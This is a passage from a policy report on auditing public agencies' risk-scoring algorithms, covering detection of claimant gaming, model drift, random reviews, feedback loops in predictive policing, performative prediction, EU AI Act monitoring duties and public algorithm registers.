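An agency that publishes its rule can look for an unusual cluster of people just on the favourable side of a threshold. Economists call this bunching, and researchers used it to find the problems in Colombia and Georgia.

The housing agency can't use its published score for this. That score is a ranking, so exactly 1% of households have each score from 0 to 99 whatever they do. It needs the estimate behind the ranking and a fixed threshold. Suppose it announces that it will check every household with an estimated chance of overpayment of 20% or more:

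| Estimated chance | Households before the announcement | Households after |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 131 | 129 |
| 18% | 119 | 124 |
| 19% | 110 | 165 |
| 20% | 101 | 52 |
| 21% | 90 | 84 |
| 22% | 81 | 80 |

There are 55 more households than before at 19% and 49 fewer at 20%. Chance would almost never produce so large a shift at exactly this point. The auditor should run the same comparison at 15% and 25%, where households have nothing to gain. If similar clusters appear there, the cause is probably something other than gaming, such as rounded incomes.

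CNAF could check for gaming around its €150 threshold for downward corrections to declared income. A new cluster of corrections averaging between €140 and €150 would suggest that some claimants had read the rule.

Bunching can't show who changed the figures or whether the changes were honest. It also misses people who cheat by more than they need to. The 45,000 Colombians with a score of 31 were well below the cutoff of 47, and only a search for repeated answers revealed them. An auditor should therefore also look for identical files, and break down the results by office and by the official who entered the data.

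Checking inputs at random helps to separate lies from corrections. The housing agency could check the incomes of all 165 households at 19%, and of 165 picked at random from further down, against employers' records. If it finds 40 understated incomes in the first group and 8 in the second, lying may explain about 32 of the 55 extra households. Some of the rest may have corrected real mistakes. People outside the office that entered the data should do the checking, since in Colombia the supervisors may have been part of the problem.

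Random checks are better at measuring gaming than at deterring it. If a household can gain €400 by hiding income and has a 2% chance of being checked, the penalty would have to exceed €20,000 to make lying unprofitable on average. No decent agency would fine a poor family that much. Raising the chance to 20% for households just below the threshold would lower that penalty to €2,000, but it would also mean checking more honest families. Making the input harder to falsify, for example by getting income data directly from employers, is often a better solution.

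Agencies also need a second measure of the same goal, one they don't use to make decisions or reward anyone. If recorded overpayments fall by a third after the housing agency publishes its rule, but random audits still find that it overpays 5% of households, people have probably become better at avoiding detection.

The second measure has to come from a source that people have no reason to distort. Some households hid their televisions from Indonesia's national survey, even though it had no connection with benefits. The retailers' sales figures were more reliable because they didn't depend on what households said. The housing agency could use rents that landlords report to the tax office, provided that landlords have no reason to misstate them. It should also avoid making the second measure a target for its staff, because they would then have a reason to distort it and the agency would need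 a third measure.

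## Detecting drift

Drift means changes over time that make a system less accurate. It can happen even if nobody tries to game the system. CNAF, for example, kept using its previous risk score for years after the government had reformed two of the benefits involved.

Banks routinely check their credit models for drift, and a public agency could copy their methods cheaply because most of them need only data the agency already has. However, an agency finds out what happened only in the cases it chose to investigate, so its model could fail in the other cases without anyone noticing. Whether the banks' methods would detect such a failure depends largely on what has changed.

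### Three kinds of change

Suppose rents rise by a fifth, so a household that paid €600 a month now pays €720. The model then has to score more high-rent households than it did in training, though a household paying €720 may be no more likely to have an overpayment than one paying €720 was before. The predictions may stay accurate if the training data included plenty of such households, but may not if it included only a few.

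In a recession, people lose shifts or change jobs and report their new income late, so the housing agency overpays 8% of households instead of 5%. The model may still rank households in roughly the right order, but its estimates of overpayment risk will be too low. If everyone's odds rise by the same factor, a household with an estimated 20% chance of an overpayment has a true chance of about 29%.

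A new eligibility rule can change the link between inputs and outcomes. Suppose the agency has always counted the wages of adult children living at home, and families often forget to report them. Parliament then decides that these wages no longer count. A family with a working 20-year-old is now much less likely to be overpaid, but the model still gives it a high score because the family's circumstances haven't changed.

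One event can cause several of these changes at once. Caputo gives the example of a model trained on pre-pandemic disability claims, which may do badly on claims involving long COVID. Such claims are a new kind of case, and a medical history that used to predict a quick recovery may no longer do so.

Data can also shift when people's circumstances have not changed. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a credit model that treats more than two recent credit enquiries as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks the whole population for marketing, everybody gains an enquiry and looks riskier. The housing agency would have a similar problem if it redesigned its claim form to ask for rent including heating.

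### The population stability index

The most widely used check for a change in the cases is the population stability index. An analyst divides an input into bands and compares the share of people in each band today with the share when the developers built the model:

index = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which is positive when a band's share has grown and negative when it has shrunk. The difference in shares has the same sign, so every band that changes adds to the total.

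Suppose half of the agency's households paid more than €700 in rent when the vendor built the model, and 60% do now. The index is

0.1 × ln(0.6 / 0.5) + (−0.1) × ln(0.4 / 0.5) = 0.018 + 0.022 = 0.04

By convention, an index value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial change. The number of households paying more than €700 has therefore risen by 2,000 without triggering an alarm. With only two bands, the high-rent share would have to reach about 66% before the index passed 0.1.

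It may be reasonable to ignore a value of 0.04. If the agency overpays 2% of households below €700 and 8% of those above it, the shift raises the overall rate from 5% to 5.6%, which adds 120 overpaid households. But the index is calculated without data on overpayments, so it would also be 0.04 if the same shift did serious harm. When adult children's wages stop counting, the index is zero because the households haven't changed.

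Changes in small groups are also easy to miss. If refugee families grow from 1% of households to 2%, or from 200 to 400, the index is only about 0.007. As an alternative, du Pisanie and colleagues discuss using the largest proportional change in any band, which here is 100%. But that measure can make small changes look large, because a group that grows from 10 households to 15 has changed by 50%.

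The usual thresholds also don't adjust for sample size. An office that sorts 100 claims a month into ten equal bands would exceed the 0.1 threshold more than a third of the time by chance alone. A standard significance test is a poor substitute because, with enough data, it reacts to trivial changes. In one example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the test firmly rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable.

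The choice of what to measure can also hide drift. An analyst who looks only at the average predicted risk may see no change if higher rents push scores up while higher wages push them down. Grouping values into bands hides any movement within a band, such as a rise in rent from €710 to €890 when both fall in the same band. If a band was empty when the developers built the model, the index becomes infinite as soon as one household falls into it. The housing agency's published score is only a ranking, so the index for it would never change. The agency would have to apply the index to the estimates behind the ranking and to each input separately.

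A low value of the index isn't evidence that the model works. The index is still worth calculating, because it takes almost no effort and can reveal changes in an agency's cases long before anyone knows the outcomes.

### When outcomes are late or missing

To find out whether the model's predictions have got worse, the agency has to compare them with outcomes, which take time to arrive. As du Pisanie and colleagues explain, a bank that accepts 100 customers with an average 5% chance of defaulting within a year expects five defaults, but has to wait a year to see how many customers actually default. CNAF's model looks for overpayments that have lasted at least six months, so one that begins in March can't count until September. An appeal can delay the outcome further.

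The housing agency reviews 1,000 households a year and doesn't know whether it overpaid the other 19,000. Researchers call outcomes like these selective labels, because the agency knows them only for the cases it chose to act on. Banks have the same problem, since they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

As before, suppose reviewers find 400 overpayments in the 1,000 selected households and miss another 600. A new rule then requires self-employed people to report their income every month instead of once a year. Many miss the deadlines, and the agency overpays 1,000 more households. The model gives self-employed people low scores because they were rarely overpaid under the old rule, so reviewers rarely open their files. The success rate therefore stays at 40%, but missed overpayments rise from 600 to 1,600.

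The agency would be more likely to notice if its model flagged the wrong people. When adult children's wages stop counting, reviewers keep checking the affected families and finding nothing, so the success rate falls. An agency's own records can therefore show that its model is flagging the wrong people, but they are poor evidence about the people it fails to flag.

### Reviewing households at random

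The agency can learn about the households that its model overlooks by choosing some reviews by lottery. Suppose it uses 200 of its 1,000 reviews for this. If it still overpays 5% of households, it will find about 10 overpayments. The usual margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.03

or about three percentage points either way. A result of 10 is therefore consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 2% to 8%.

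A sample of this size is likely to reveal a large rise in the overpayment rate, but it can easily miss a smaller one. Suppose the agency treats 16 or more overpayments in the sample as an alarm. If the true rate is still 5%, the chance of a false alarm is about 4% each year. If the rate has doubled to 10%, as it did after the new rule for self-employed people, the chance of an alarm is roughly 86%. If it has risen to 7%, which means 400 more overpaid households, the chance is about one in three.

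Halving the margin of error would take four times as many reviews, which would occupy most of the agency's staff. The agency could instead combine three years of random reviews, which would cut the margin to about 1.7 points. That works well for measuring a stable rate but badly for detecting drift, because a problem that began in the third year would affect only a third of the sample. CNAF's 6,000 random audits a year give it a margin of about one point.

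Random reviews also have drawbacks. If 200 reviews chosen by the model found overpayments at the average rate, they would uncover 80 instead of 10. The lottery also checks about 190 households that owe nothing, compared with 120 if the model chose. An agency could reasonably decide to draw fewer than 200, but one that draws none can't tell whether its model still works for most of the people it scores. The agency shouldn't tell reviewers which files came from the lottery, since they may look less carefully at households that nobody suspects.

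### Arrest predictions for a younger generation

The link between inputs and outcomes can change a great deal within a generation. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, studied 1,057 people from a project that began following Chicago children in the mid-1990s. They trained models on people born between 1979 and 1988 to predict whether they would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s, whose arrest records they followed until 2020.

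One model used a few classic risk factors: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. Another could use 35 characteristics, including details of the neighbourhood. On average, both models' predictions closely matched the arrest rates of the older group used to train them.

For the younger group, the simple model overpredicted arrests by 89% and the larger one by 56%. Where the simple model predicted a 40% chance of arrest, the police arrested about 21% of people. Overprediction occurred in all the racial and ethnic groups the researchers examined, so they treat it as a separate problem from racial bias. Adding arrests at 17 or 18 as an input helped, but the models still overpredicted later arrests by about 67% and 35%.

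A common test of such models would have barely detected this. The test measures how often a model scores a randomly chosen person whom the police arrested higher than one whom they didn't. For the larger model, that figure fell only from 73% to 71%. An agency that monitored only this figure would probably have thought its model was fine, even though the model overstated the risk by more than half.

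The ranking also had problems. Montana and colleagues trained new models on the younger group and compared them with the old ones. Of the people the old models put in the riskiest quarter, the new models put only 53% there on average. The researchers attribute this to social change, because different methods applied to the older group agreed much more closely. But some of the difference may be due to chance, because the new models learned from only one of the study's four age groups, and comparing methods doesn't show how much a ranking would vary with a different sample of people.

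Lowering everyone's predicted risk by the same amount wouldn't have fixed the old models. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group but a higher risk in the younger group. Family poverty predicted arrest in the older group but had no clear link with it in the younger group.

Major types of arrest in Chicago fell by at least two-thirds over this period. An earlier analysis of the same data attributed the differences between the generations about equally to changes in criminal behaviour and in policing. Some of those trends have since levelled off or reversed, so a model trained on the years with fewer arrests could underpredict later arrests.

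In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, Neil, Sampson and Nagin (2021) had already recommended separating errors in the level of risk from errors in the ranking, and considered the level more relevant to policy. A judge who hears that a defendant belongs to the riskiest tenth may detain him, even if that group is now much less likely to reoffend than it used to be. The housing agency is less exposed to this error because it checks the top 1,000 households whatever their estimated risk. But it still needs to know the level of risk to decide whether checking that many is justified.

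The Chicago study sampled the general population and didn't test a tool that courts were using. Its researchers call for similar work on people who already have an arrest or conviction. In *Marked by Time* (2026), Sampson, who worked on both studies, argues more broadly that changes in violence, policing and lead exposure undermine any timeless rule for predicting crime. This is a convincing reason to test the tools that courts use, but it can't show how large their errors are.

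Tools can stay in use long enough for such errors to arise. New York City's Criminal Justice Agency developed a tool in 2003 to predict whether defendants would miss their court dates, and used it without an update until 2020. Those 17 years equal the largest age gap between the two groups in the Chicago study. Montana and colleagues recommend updating tools more often, but they don't know how often is enough. They also suggest giving recent cases more weight in training and adding measures of social conditions, although the neighbourhood statistics they tried made no difference.

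### What to settle in advance

If the housing agency's random reviews find 17 overpayments and nobody has agreed what counts as too many, the manager who bought the model can easily call it bad luck. Caputo would have agencies state, as part of each system's dossier, how they will detect drift and which thresholds trigger a review. For the housing agency, such a plan might look like this:

| Measure | How often | What triggers a review |
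|---|---|---|
| Stability index for each input and for the estimate behind the score | Monthly | 0.1 or more |
| Share of households in each district and family type | Monthly | A rise or fall of more than half |
| Overpayments found in selected households, compared with the number predicted | Every three months | A quarter more or fewer than predicted |
| 200 random reviews | Yearly | 16 or more overpayments |
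| Benefit rules, claim forms and data sources | Before any change | Any change that affects an input or the definition of an overpayment |

An agency doesn't need statistics for the last row. It usually knows about a new eligibility rule months before the rule takes effect, so it can test the model against the rule without waiting for the success rate to fall.

More checks produce more false alarms, and staff who investigate too many may start to ignore them. If the agency monitors 20 inputs every month, it makes 240 comparisons a year, and a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce two or three false alarms. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest using more than one threshold, so that a small change prompts some investigation and a large one shows that the model needs rebuilding. They would also set stricter thresholds for models whose errors could do more damage. By that reasoning, a child-protection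 model should have stricter thresholds than one that schedules boiler inspections.

Somebody also has to be responsible for looking at the results. The *Model Development Lifecycle* (2021), a guide by Nicholson Consulting and New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, assigns responsibility for approving new systems. It calls for separate sign-offs on analytics, business use, communication, IT and ethics, and for a more senior owner to authorise the launch. Under the guide, risks are never closed, and every measure that controls them should have an owner. If a risk becomes more serious, responsibility may pass to somebody else. An agency could treat drift as one of these risks and name the official who owns the random reviews.

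A public agency needs to name the official who receives alarms, not just a department, and that official needs the power to act on them. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, gives similar advice in an article for smaller firms, warning that an organisation chart doesn't prove anyone is overseeing a system. The evidence it recommends includes a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to make decisions, the trigger for intervening and the person to alert.

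### Monitoring under the AI Act

European law makes some of this compulsory for high-risk systems. Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to set up a monitoring system based on a written plan, which forms part of the technical documentation. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on how the AI system performs throughout its lifetime. The data must be good enough to show whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the analysis should cover how it interacts with other AI systems.

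The main duty falls on the system's provider, often a vendor, but the agency using it has most of the evidence. The Act partly addresses this by giving the agency duties of its own. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* explains that users must monitor the system according to its instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If they control the input data, they must also make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This duty would arguably cover the rent figures that the housing agency failed to update.

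Article 72 requires monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks, but it doesn't set a threshold for drift or require random reviews. The housing agency's vendor could therefore analyse only the 1,000 households that reviewers checked and report a steady success rate of 40%. A regulator might object that this isn't enough to evaluate the system, but the agency would be safer if it put random reviews in the contract and agreed who pays for them.

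The European Commission may provide more detail in its guidance on monitoring plans, which must include a template. The guidance is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk requirements begin to apply to Annex III systems. The most useful addition to the template would be a question about how the provider knows what happened in cases that nobody investigated.

The monitoring duty doesn't cover sensitive operational data held by law-enforcement authorities that use a system. A company that provides a tool for predicting arrests might therefore never receive the records it would need to find out that the tool overestimates the risk for a younger generation.

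## Detecting feedback that amplifies past decisions

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the model on recent cases. But if the housing agency retrains on its own reviews, the model partly learns where the previous version sent the reviewers. An early imbalance between two districts can then persist or grow, even if their households are equally likely to be overpaid. Researchers agree that this can happen in a mathematical model but disagree about how common it is in real agencies. An agency's records might not reveal it.

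### Two districts with the same rate

Suppose the agency overpays 5% of households in each of two districts, North and South, but 60% of the overpayments in its past records come from North because reviewers used to check more households there. If the agency divides its 1,000 reviews in the same proportion, it sends 600 to North and 400 to South. Reviewers pick households at random within each district and notice every overpayment, so they find 30 in North and 20 in South. The new findings also split 60/40, and a manager who compares them with the old records will probably think overpayments are more common in North.

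This imbalance persists but doesn't grow unless the agency gives the district with more findings a larger share of reviews than its share of recorded findings. In the extreme case, the agency sends all 1,000 reviews to that district, North. It then finds 50 overpayments there and none in South, and a model trained on those findings would give the agency no reason to review South again.

Dividing findings by reviews exposes the first problem, because 30 out of 600 and 20 out of 400 are both 5%. It can't help with the second, because nobody can calculate a rate from zero reviews. The agency is therefore more likely to detect a loop before it becomes severe than afterwards.

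### The urn model

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analyses this process using a mathematical model with one police officer, two areas and an urn of red and black balls. Red balls stand for recorded crimes in the first area and black balls for those in the second. Every day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If he discovers a crime there, he adds another ball of the same colour.

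The basic model assumes that the officer discovers crime at its true rate, that residents report no crimes, and that the police keep only a count of crimes in each area. The officer isn't biased, so any distortion comes from the choice of where to patrol.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends only on luck and the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones, the red share will usually settle between 50% and 70%. If it starts with three red and two black, the area with fewer records at first has nearly a one-in-three chance of ending up with most of the patrols.

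Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer will eventually spend practically all his time in the second area. But if the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and never loses any, he will typically have to record trillions of crimes before he spends 90% of his days there.

The effect is much faster when the rates differ more or the model discards old records, as many real models do. Ensign and colleagues simulated two areas of Oakland, California, with about 3.7 and 2.8 drug incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing after every round. Dividing an officer's time in proportion to crime would have put him in the first area 57% of the time. Over 1,000 simulated days, the share of his time assigned to that area by the urn moved towards 100%.

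Residents' reports weaken the loop, because people can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports count as much as the officer's discoveries, the formula in the paper gives the busier Oakland area about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 57%. The error is this small only if residents of both areas report crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime.

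### Correcting for where people looked

Their remedy is to discount discoveries from places that the police visit often. If the officer spends 90% of his days in one area, the software discards 90% of the crimes he discovers there and 10% of those he discovers in the other area. It then adds crimes to the records in proportion to the true rates.

Statisticians can get the same effect without discarding data by dividing each finding by the chance that somebody would look, a method known as Horvitz-Thompson estimation. In the housing agency's first example, a household had a 6% chance of review in North and a 4% chance in South:

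North: 30 / 0.06 = 500 overpayments

South: 20 / 0.04 = 500 overpayments

Both estimates are correct, but the agency can make them only if it knows how likely it was to check each household, including those it didn't check. Every household must also have had some chance of being checked. If the agency checks only households in North, the calculation for South is zero divided by zero.

The correction is also unreliable when the chance of review is very small. If reviewers check only 10 of South's 10,000 households, they will most likely find one overpayment or none, which the correction turns into an estimate of 1,000 or 0. Nor can the correction account for reviewers who notice only half the overpayments in South, because the recorded rate depends on detection as well as on the chance of review.

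An agency can apply the correction without seeing inside a vendor's model, because it only has to filter or reweight the input data. Ensign and colleagues tested the correction on the crime-prediction software PredPol. In 300 runs of a year-long simulation, the uncorrected software's predictions varied widely, while the corrected predictions stayed around the true ratio but were still noisy.

### Evidence from Oakland, Los Angeles and Baltimore

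Ensign and colleagues built on the best-known study of feedback in policing, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's drug-crime records and compared the results with estimates of where drug users lived. They made these estimates by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that resembled the city's.

Drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but recorded drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two mostly non-white, low-income clusters as elsewhere. The algorithm selected the places that already had the most recorded arrests. It would have targeted black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. This shows that the algorithm would have reproduced an existing imbalance, but not that it would have worsened it.

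Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation in which police discovered 20% more crime wherever the software sent them. As these discoveries entered the data, the algorithm predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the targeted places. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if extra patrols uncovered extra crime but doesn't measure how much they uncover.

Critics objected that PredPol used crime reports rather than arrests, and that it didn't predict drug crime at all. Lum responds in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data included reports as well as arrests, and that she and Isaac chose drug crime because they could compare it with a health survey. She also argues that the feedback loop doesn't depend on the original bias, because even representative data would become unrepresentative if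 patrols uncovered extra crime. This last reply is the most persuasive, but it applies only if crimes discovered by officers make up a meaningful share of the data, which may not be the case for burglary because victims usually report it.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used data from a field trial in three Los Angeles police divisions. Each day between late 2011 and early 2013, officers received a map of 20 small target areas. Either an algorithm's map or a human analyst's was picked at random. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. Each racial and ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between days with the algorithm's map and days with the analyst's.

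According to the American Mathematical Society, PredPol grew out of research by Brantingham and others, so Brantingham was partly evaluating his own work. The randomised trial is still much better evidence about arrests than a simulation. However, it couldn't easily have detected a feedback loop that builds slowly, because the algorithm and the analysts alternated within the same divisions, and any change patrols made to the records would have affected both.

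Arrests were also about twice as common in the algorithm's target areas as in the analysts'. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to higher crime there, since the number of arrests per crime was similar or lower. But if the police had trained the model on arrests, those extra arrests would have gone into the next forecast. The researchers warn that their result may not hold for a model that uses data on arrests, or on crimes that police have more discretion to pursue.

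Human planning can produce the same loop. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, compared predictive software in Baltimore with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with high recorded crime. Both developed feedback loops. Over 300 simulated days, the predictive software was more accurate and less biased on average, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period. With all crime records from 2018 and 2019, some versions drifted towards over-policing white neighbourhoods, the opposite of what happened in Oakland. An agency therefore can't assume it knows which group a loop will affect.

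Semsar and colleagues also describe two earlier simulations that help separate feedback from bad data. In the first, Chapman and others scattered invented crimes evenly and at random. Hot spots appeared after 48 days when police discoveries were fed back into PredPol, but none formed without that feedback. In the second, Akpinar and others simulated crimes in Bogotá and found that software predicted fewer hot spots wherever victims reported less, whatever the true crime rate. That simulation included no police patrols, so the error came entirely from uneven reporting.

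*Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) cites an investigation by The Markup, a news outlet, which found that crime predictions in US cities were often orders of magnitude higher in neighbourhoods that weren't predominantly white. This serious disparity could come from uneven reporting, old policing habits, real differences in crime or a feedback loop. To tell these causes apart, investigators would need to know where officers went and what they found there under each version of the forecast. The Markup (2021) reported that few independent reviews had been done because companies hadn't released their raw data.

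None of these studies follows a police force's own data through several rounds of retraining. They show that loops are possible and what makes them worse, but they are weak evidence about how common loops are. The absence of observed cases doesn't mean loops are rare, because few forces seem to publish the data needed to find them.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the housing example, the loop distorts only the records, because reviewing North more often doesn't create overpayments there. Other forecasts change the outcome itself. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread. The forecast leads to drastic public-health measures, then looks wrong because the measures worked.

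A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. Suppose the agency builds a model to predict which families will fall behind with their rent, and suspends payments to those with high scores until it has checked their claims. Some of these families will fall behind because of the suspension, and the model will look accurate.

Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for forecasts that affect the data later used to judge them. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, distinguishes stable models from optimal ones. A model is stable if retraining it on the data its own use produces would give the same model. It is optimal if no other model would make smaller errors when each is judged on the data its own use produces.

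A stable model can be badly wrong. When both districts have a 5% rate, a 60/40 split of reviews produces a 60/40 split of findings, so the rule is stable. The same is true of a 70/30 split or any other. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the gap between a stable model and the optimal one can be arbitrarily large.

Comparing predictions with outcomes catches many kinds of drift but may not detect this feedback. A model that predicted 30 findings in North and 20 in South would be exactly right. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that a model can influence outcomes while making predictions that no efficient test could distinguish from those outcomes.

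An optimal model, meaning one with the smallest prediction error, isn't necessarily good for the public. The rent-arrears model could score well because suspensions based on its predictions cause the hardship it predicts. To check for this, an auditor could compare 200 families just above the threshold with 200 just below it. If 30 families in the first group and only 14 in the second later fell behind with their rent, the suspensions would be a likely cause, because the two groups had almost the same predicted risk.

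*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) goes too far in claiming that performative prediction occurs whenever a model's prediction concerns people, because a score that nobody sees or acts on changes nothing. But public agencies usually act on their scores, so they should at least estimate how large the effect is.

### Does yearly retraining count as learning?

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act, set out in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release. Developers must design these systems to minimise the risk that biased outputs influence their later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that arise.

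The rule clearly covers a model that updates itself after every case, but it may not cover a housing model that the vendor retrains every January and leaves unchanged for the rest of the year. *It's complicated* (2025), a legal analysis, stresses that the duty applies only to systems that keep learning after release. The vendor could argue that its model does not keep learning after release, because each January's version is a new, finished product.

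Engineers often use the word more broadly. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), for example, describes both periodic retraining and continuous updating as ways for a system to learn over time. The rule's purpose also supports a broad reading. If last year's model decided which households reviewers checked, its mistakes can influence the next version whether the vendor retrains it nightly or yearly.

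A related rule makes the narrow reading less attractive to vendors. Substantially modifying a high-risk system triggers a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the developer planned and documented them in the first assessment. A vendor that relies on this exemption for yearly retraining can hardly deny that its model continues to learn. But it may not need the exemption, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification already excludes changes planned at the first assessment.

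The Brussels think tank CERRE published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) in a series that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft. The paper lists among its ambiguous cases a recruitment model that an employer periodically retrains on the latest 12 months of applications, and asks the Commission for examples of what does and doesn't count as a substantial modification. The Commission should also clarify what does and doesn't fall under Article 15(4).

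Even a broad reading of Article 15(4) may not cover the housing model, because the model's outputs influence its future inputs without the model learning. The model uses previous findings against a household as an input. If a review finds an error, the household's score goes up and the household becomes more likely to face another review, which may find something else. This loop can run for years without any retraining.

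### What to log

An agency doesn't have to wait for the law to become clear. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests questions for developers, including whether their system learns after release and whether it learns from its own outputs, human feedback or decisions. To answer them for the housing model, the agency needs three facts about each case:

| What to log | Sample entry |
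|---|---|
| Why the agency selected the case | Model score (other options: lottery, tip-off, reviewer's own choice) |
| Its chance of selection at the time | 6% |
| Where each earlier finding came from | Overpayment found in March last year, in a review that version 1 of the model selected |

The reason matters because different routes produce different kinds of evidence. If neighbours in North send in more tip-offs, North will have more findings even if the model treats both districts alike, and an auditor who doesn't know the reason might blame the model.

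The chance of selection is easy to calculate for a lottery. It is harder for a model that always selects the 1,000 households with the highest scores, because those households are certain to be reviewed and the rest have no chance. The random review sample solves this by giving every household some chance of review. If a reviewer picks a case on a hunch, its chance of selection is unknown, so the agency should leave it out of the correction rather than guess.

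Police forces would need to record how long officers spend in each place. This is feasible because officers in the Los Angeles trial used the computers in their cars to log when they entered and left the target areas.

The agency can use the origin of each finding to test directly for a feedback loop. Before it releases version 3, it can train the model twice, once on all past findings and once on findings weighted to account for their chance of selection. Suppose the first model would send 66% of reviews to North and the second 51%. The gap suggests that past choices about where to look are influencing the new version. If the gap is wider than it was for version 2, the loop is probably growing.

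The agency could also leave the cases its model selected out of the training data. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) reports that the US tax service trains its main risk model on audits from a random sample and leaves out its ordinary enforcement audits. CNAF trains on random audits too. This is the cleanest solution, but it needs a large random sample. The housing agency's 200 random reviews a year would find too few overpayments to train a model, so it would probably have to use its other reviews and correct for how it chose them.

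When the agency shares a finding, it should include what prompted it. Suppose the tax office opens a check because a housing payment was suspended, and the housing model later uses the tax office's record as an input. The record will look like independent evidence against the household. An auditor can discover that it began with the housing model's own score only if both agencies recorded what prompted the check.

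## What the rules require and what agencies publish

An agency can keep good records and publish almost none of them. Several governments now require agencies to disclose their algorithms, often in a register, a public list of the systems they use (called an inventory in the United States). Supporters see registers as a starting point for outside scrutiny, but critics think they let agencies look accountable without helping anyone challenge a decision.

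Most of the rules cover what a system is for much better than how an agency measures its goal:

| Rules | Decision logs | Objectives | Proxies | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: memorandum M-25-21 and the yearly inventory | No | Problem to solve and expected benefits | Description of the data; demographic inputs | Yes, for high-impact systems in use |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Existence of audit trails and override logs, but not necessarily their contents | Reasons for automating | Data sources and bias testing | Regular reviews |
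| UK: Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard | No | Purpose and expected benefits | Data and model design | Maintenance and performance |
| EU: database of high-risk AI systems | No (systems must keep logs, but not in the database) | Intended purpose | Brief description of inputs and operating logic | Only whether the system is in use |
| Netherlands: national algorithm register | No | Goal and impact | One free-text field for all data | Risks; whether the system keeps learning |
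| Australia: privacy policies, from 10 December 2026 | No | Kinds of decisions, but not their aims | Kinds of personal information used | No |

Decision logs contain personal data, so it makes sense not to publish them. The gap in the proxies column is harder to defend. On the American form, the housing agency could truthfully write that it wants to correct housing payments, that its system produces a risk score and that its data come from claims and past reviews. A reader wouldn't learn that the model looks only for overpayments, or that reviewers used to check more households in North.

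The American rules cover monitoring in the most detail, but mainly for "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For high-impact systems already in use, agencies must answer nine extra questions, including ones about testing, independent review, staff training and appeals. The housing agency might avoid these questions by arguing that its reviewers, not the score, decide whether to suspend a payment.

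Australia's new duty is the narrowest. If it had applied to Robodebt, the department could have complied by stating that a program used income data to calculate debts, without mentioning averaging. Even that disclosure will be new for many agencies. IDM's article on agencies' transparency reported on a review of 23 agencies, which found that only four disclosed their use of automated decision-making and none had published guidelines on it.

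### Systems missing from the lists

Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018 to condense visa applications into short summaries for officers. Immigration lawyers complained that refusals had become generic. The department replies that Chinook is an Excel-based tool that makes no decisions and isn't AI. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found no system called Chinook in the federal AI register that Canada published in November 2025, though it may be listed under another description. Only 42 of the government's more than 200 departments and agencies appear in the register.

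The EU's definition of AI could leave out important systems too. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, point out that the European Commission's guidelines give logistic regression as an example of a method that isn't AI. CNAF's risk score uses logistic regression, so although the guidelines aren't binding, CNAF could cite them to argue that the score doesn't belong in the EU database. That database wasn't yet operating in February 2026, and its entries on policing, migration, asylum and border control will be in a section closed to the public.

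Voluntary registers have even larger gaps. Germany has no national register. The closest thing is the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), where federal bodies can choose to list their systems. It had 115 active systems in May 2026, up from 46 at its launch in January 2025. Peljto and colleagues found none from the Federal Criminal Police, despite credible reports that German police use AI. They also cite a 2024 Dutch study by Nieuwenhuizen in which more than half of municipalities had registered nothing.

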